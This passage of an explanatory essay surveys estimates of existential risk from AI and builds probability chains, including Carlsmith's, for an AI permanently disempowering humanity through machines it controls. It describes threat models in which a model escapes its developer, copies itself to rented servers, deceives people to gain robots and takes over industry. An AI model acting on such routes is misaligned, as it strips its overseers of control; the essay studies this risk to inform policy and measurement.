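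In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI builds the nanotechnology, so a participant who found it likely could have counted it under AI, weapons or both. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are presumably more worried about them than most people. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, though some may have meant zero, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

In Sandberg and Bostrom's survey, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from all causes was 19%. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord similarly put the risk of existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in six, and the risk from AI alone at one in ten. Ord worked at the same Oxford institute as Sandberg and Bostrom, so his estimate is only weak confirmation of the survey's result.

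### Forecasters and AI researchers

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included experts on particular risks and superforecasters, who have unusually good records on short-term questions. They made forecasts up to 2100, debated them in teams for months, and revised them. The AI experts' median forecast was a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. For AI killing more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were 12% and about 2%.

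*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) describes forecasters' and experts' risk estimates as differing by roughly a factor of ten. Neither group clearly deserves more trust. The forecasters' good record on elections and oil prices may not carry over to an unprecedented event, and some experts chose to study AI risk because they were already worried about it.

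AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It published its latest results in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% responded, and the group analysed 1,580 of the replies.

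In one question, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a chance of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

In the 2023 survey, answers varied widely around the median, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%, as Kauk reports. Answers also depend heavily on wording. In the latest survey, researchers expected an even chance by 2042 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. When AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Two questions that sound almost equivalent produced answers 56 years apart, so small differences between surveys of extinction risk shouldn't carry much weight.

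Critics also worry about who replies. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey, while the survey's lead researcher argued in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underrate its methods. In the extreme case that everyone who ignored the latest invitation would have given less than 10%, the true share giving at least 10% would be about 5% instead of 51%. In 2023, most groups that the researchers could compare replied at similar rates. This is reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have been more likely to reply.

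A newer study used a much lower threshold for disaster. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds of anonymous ratings in late 2025. They gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. An outcome could count as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people (about 0.01% of humanity) or cost more than $100 billion, so a cyberattack that injured nobody could qualify.

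IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* compares these results with the 2022 tournament's figure of nearly 3% for extinction. The comparison needs care because the two numbers cover different disasters and different periods. The 3% is also the experts' estimate, which was about eight times the superforecasters'.

### Personal estimates and answers from AI

Individual researchers often give higher numbers than the survey medians. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows AI development. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said at least 10%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý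 výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

Irving's and Nanda's estimates come from interviews by Palisade Research, a nonprofit that found participants through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative. The estimates are good evidence that serious worry exists inside the companies, but they reveal little about how common it is.

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that nobody knows how to estimate it. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he mentioned persuasion, biological viruses and cyberattacks as routes, along with "countless other ways". His 10% covers every route together, so it doesn't give a separate risk for robots or nanotechnology,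 which could be among the other ways.

Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was also 10%, and their answers varied much less than people's did. This is not independent support, because models trained on the same published estimates would tend to repeat them. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

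### Why these numbers don't measure the physical danger

A respondent's estimate of the chance of extinction combines several judgements into one number. One respondent might think that a hostile AI would easily defeat humanity but that companies will probably avoid building one. Another might expect hostile AIs to be common but bad at manufacturing. Both could answer 10%, even though they disagree about how physically dangerous a hostile AI would be.

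The AI Impacts question also combines extinction with disempowerment, which may require far fewer machines than extinction would. The respondents are machine learning experts, most of whom have presumably never run a factory or tried to build a molecular machine. Their answers are better evidence about future software than about how quickly an AI could replace the people who make physical parts such as gearboxes.

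A survey would be more useful if respondents assumed that the AI had a hostile goal. For example, they could estimate how likely an AI with internet access would be to build a self-sufficient industrial base within ten years, then do the same for an AI that governments had already put in charge of factories. Chemists, manufacturing engineers and military planners could answer alongside AI researchers. The difference between the two estimates would show how much the danger depends on human cooperation.

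Some existing forecasts cover robotics but not the harm it could cause. In April 2026, Denain and Rivière announced that Epoch had released a series of questions on the future of robotics with Metaculus, a forecasting website. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that recent rounds of the institute's regular expert survey also covered robotics. Researchers can score such forecasts within a few years, but nobody will be able to score most forecasts of extinction. The robotics questions don't cover who would control the machines or why.

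### What companies and governments count

Companies that build advanced AI publish frameworks that list dangerous capabilities and set thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards. In the versions they published in 2025, the three leading companies covered similar ground:

- OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* set thresholds for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI.
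- Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for automated AI research. It treated cyberattacks as a subject to watch.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covered the same kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation, and discussed models that might undermine human control.

None of the companies' 2025 lists had a separate threshold for operating robots or automating factories. Companies revise these documents often, so the lists may not match the current rules.

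The frameworks cover physical harm in one area, biological weapons. The threshold there concerns whether a model could help someone design and make one, but it mostly measures help given to a person who can do the physical work and already has a laboratory. OpenAI's framework also listed "autonomous replication" as a subject for research, but the term referred to an AI copying itself between computers, not a factory building copies of itself.

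The preamble to the European Union's AI Act mentions a model's capacity to control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure. The 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the act, includes control of physical systems among the capabilities they should consider. The code requires developers of the most advanced models to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Control of physical systems can therefore form part of an assessment, but it has no threshold of its own.

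The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes a similar approach. It has sections on cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control, but none specifically on robots or automated manufacturing.

### Should anyone track physical access separately?

The main argument for tracking physical access separately is that it can make a temporary failure permanent. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control and copies itself to rented servers. If people still run the power stations, they have some chance of finding the servers or cutting the electricity. If the model also controls robots that can generate power and repair computers, people may lose that chance. The model's hacking skill is the same in both cases, so a cyber threshold would not distinguish between them.

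Large factories are also hard to hide, and governments already collect statistics on the land, workers and electricity that factories use. Once robots can maintain the whole supply chain, it will be too late to start deciding how to respond.

The argument against adding a robotics threshold is that other abilities would give earlier warning. To obtain robots without permission, an AI would first have to deceive people, break into computers or work for long periods without supervision, and tests for those abilities already exist. An engineered disease could also cause a catastrophe long before robots could replace human workers. Evaluators have limited time, and another threshold could distract them from more urgent tests.

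Making a company responsible for this also poses a practical problem. A developer can test its model before release, but the robots may belong to thousands of other firms that buy them later. The model's physical access could grow from almost none to a great deal within a year, without anyone changing the model.

It would probably be better to divide the work. Companies can test whether a model can operate unfamiliar machines or design new ones, and governments can track what automated industry can do without people. Tracking industry is closer to collecting economic statistics than to testing models, so it would take little of the evaluators' time. This weakens the main argument against doing it.

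### A worked estimate

Another way to estimate the risk is to assign a probability to each part of the argument and multiply the probabilities. The example below does this for the claim that, by 2070, an AI will permanently disempower humanity using machines it controls. The probabilities are invented for illustration, and each assumes that everything above it has already happened.

| What has to happen | Sceptic | Proponent | Proponent's figure divided by sceptic's |
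|---|---|---|---|
| Motive: a very capable AI has a goal or order that leads it to try | 10% | 70% | 7 |
| Access: it gets enough control of people or machines to begin | 60% | 95% | 1.6 |
| Design: it works out what to build | 30% | 90% | 3 |
| Fabrication: a first version works | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Scaling: it makes enough copies and can maintain them | 5% | 70% | 14 |
| Use: the machines take control and people never recover it | 20% | 80% | 4 |
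| All six | 0.009% | 30% | about 3,400 |

The sceptic's estimate is about 1 in 11,000 and the proponent's is nearly 1 in 3. Scaling makes the largest difference. Adopting only the proponent's figure for scaling would raise the sceptic's estimate to about 1 in 800, while adopting only the proponent's figure for motive would raise it to about 1 in 1,600.

They nearly agree about access because AI agents have already broken into companies and people have accepted jobs from an AI. They disagree most about scaling because nobody has seen an industrial system maintain and copy itself without human workers.

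*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that disempowerment is permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain their influence, so the last step contains two questions. The sceptic's 20% could mean a 50% chance that people lose control and, if they do, a 40% chance that they never get it back. Extinction would also end human influence, so adding its probability to a broad estimate of lost influence would count some outcomes twice.

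### Steps that depend on each other

Treating the steps as independent can make the total probability much too low. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI becomes capable enough to have an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the five steps after motive, and an 80% chance that it stays weaker and has only a 10% chance at each step.

The average chance of success at any one step is 24%, but the chance of succeeding at all five is about 6.6%. That is roughly 80 times the 0.08% given by multiplying the five averages, because nearly all the success happens in the case where AI is very capable. An AI that gets through the first two steps is probably very capable, so the estimates for the remaining steps should rise.

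Dependence can also lower the total. If early incidents reveal a harmful motive, governments may restrict access when it matters most. Someone who raises every estimate to correct for dependence would miss this.

### Several routes to the same outcome

The chain also covers only one route. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI has the motive to disempower humanity, and that an AI with this motive has three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success. The total risk is 1% with one route and about 2.7% with all three. More routes cannot raise the total above 10%, because every route requires the motive.

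The sceptic's 5% for scaling makes sense if an AI has to build an industry while people resist, but much less sense if people build the industry for their own reasons and hand over the controls, as they do in *AI 2027*. If that made scaling 60% likely and left the other figures unchanged, the sceptic's total would rise twelvefold, to about 1 in 900. To defend the lower total, a sceptic has to explain why people would not build such an industry and hand over the controls, or why they could easily take them back.

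### Carlsmith's estimate

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a well-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that can outperform people at important tasks, make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power would help them. His estimates ran to 2070:

| Premise | Probability | Running total |
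|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

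More of Carlsmith's premises concern why dangerous systems might exist than how they would win. Nearly everything about robots, factories and human resistance falls under the fifth premise. Lowering the probability of that premise alone from 40% to 5% would reduce his total to about 0.6%, while raising it to 90% would increase the total to about 12%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen above 10%. The structure of his argument had not changed, so the revision shows how much such totals can depend on their author's judgement. The results varied far more when other people assigned probabilities to the same premises. The philosopher David Thorstad arrived at about 0.00002% and Nate Soares at more than 77%.

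The method shows where people disagree, though it doesn't produce agreement. Two people who gave 1% and 50% on a survey would have little to discuss from those numbers alone. If their estimates differed mainly on Carlsmith's fifth premise, they could look for evidence about factories and defences. If they differed mainly on the fourth, they would have to study how AI systems behave.

### Signs that would change the estimate

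Several measurements could change the physical part of these estimates:

- The human labour in each robot, counting the people who make its gearboxes, motors and chips.
- The longest time a factory, mine or power station keeps running with nobody on site, including after something breaks.
- The number of prototypes an AI needs before a new machine works, and how many of the corrections come from people.
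- How many general-purpose robots a single company can update remotely, and what those robots can repair.
- The first three-dimensional structure built by mechanosynthesis, followed by a working motor.
- Cases in which an AI agent obtains industrial equipment or physical labour without permission.

Existing data give a rough baseline for the labour needed to build a humanoid robot. According to Denain and Rivière, the American robot maker Agility plans to employ 500 people at a factory with a stated target of 10,000 humanoids a year. If each person worked 2,000 hours a year, each robot would take 100 hours of labour. Denain and Rivière suspect the factory will reach only about 60% of its target, which would raise the figure to about 167 hours. Their staffing estimate for making ten million robots a year implies 8 to 24 hours per robot.

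Cutting the human labour needed to build a robot from 100 hours to ten would be impressive, but ordinary mass production could achieve it. Those hours would also include only work inside the robot factory. For self-replication, the most important figure is the human labour still needed across the whole supply chain, including repairs.

These measurements could change both sides' estimates in the worked example. If several countries had factories, mines and power plants that ran for a year without people, a sceptic could hardly keep the estimate for scaling at 5%. Raising it to 50% would multiply the sceptic's total by ten. If very capable AI had been cheap for a decade and the labour needed across the supply chain had barely fallen, a proponent should lower their 70% estimate. Lowering it to 10% would cut the proponent's total from 30% to about 4%.

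Much of this information is private because manufacturers have commercial reasons not to reveal how many people they need, how often their machines break down or who can update their robots. Governments could require large robot makers to report it, as they already require banks and power companies to report on their operations. Forecasters could then make testable predictions.
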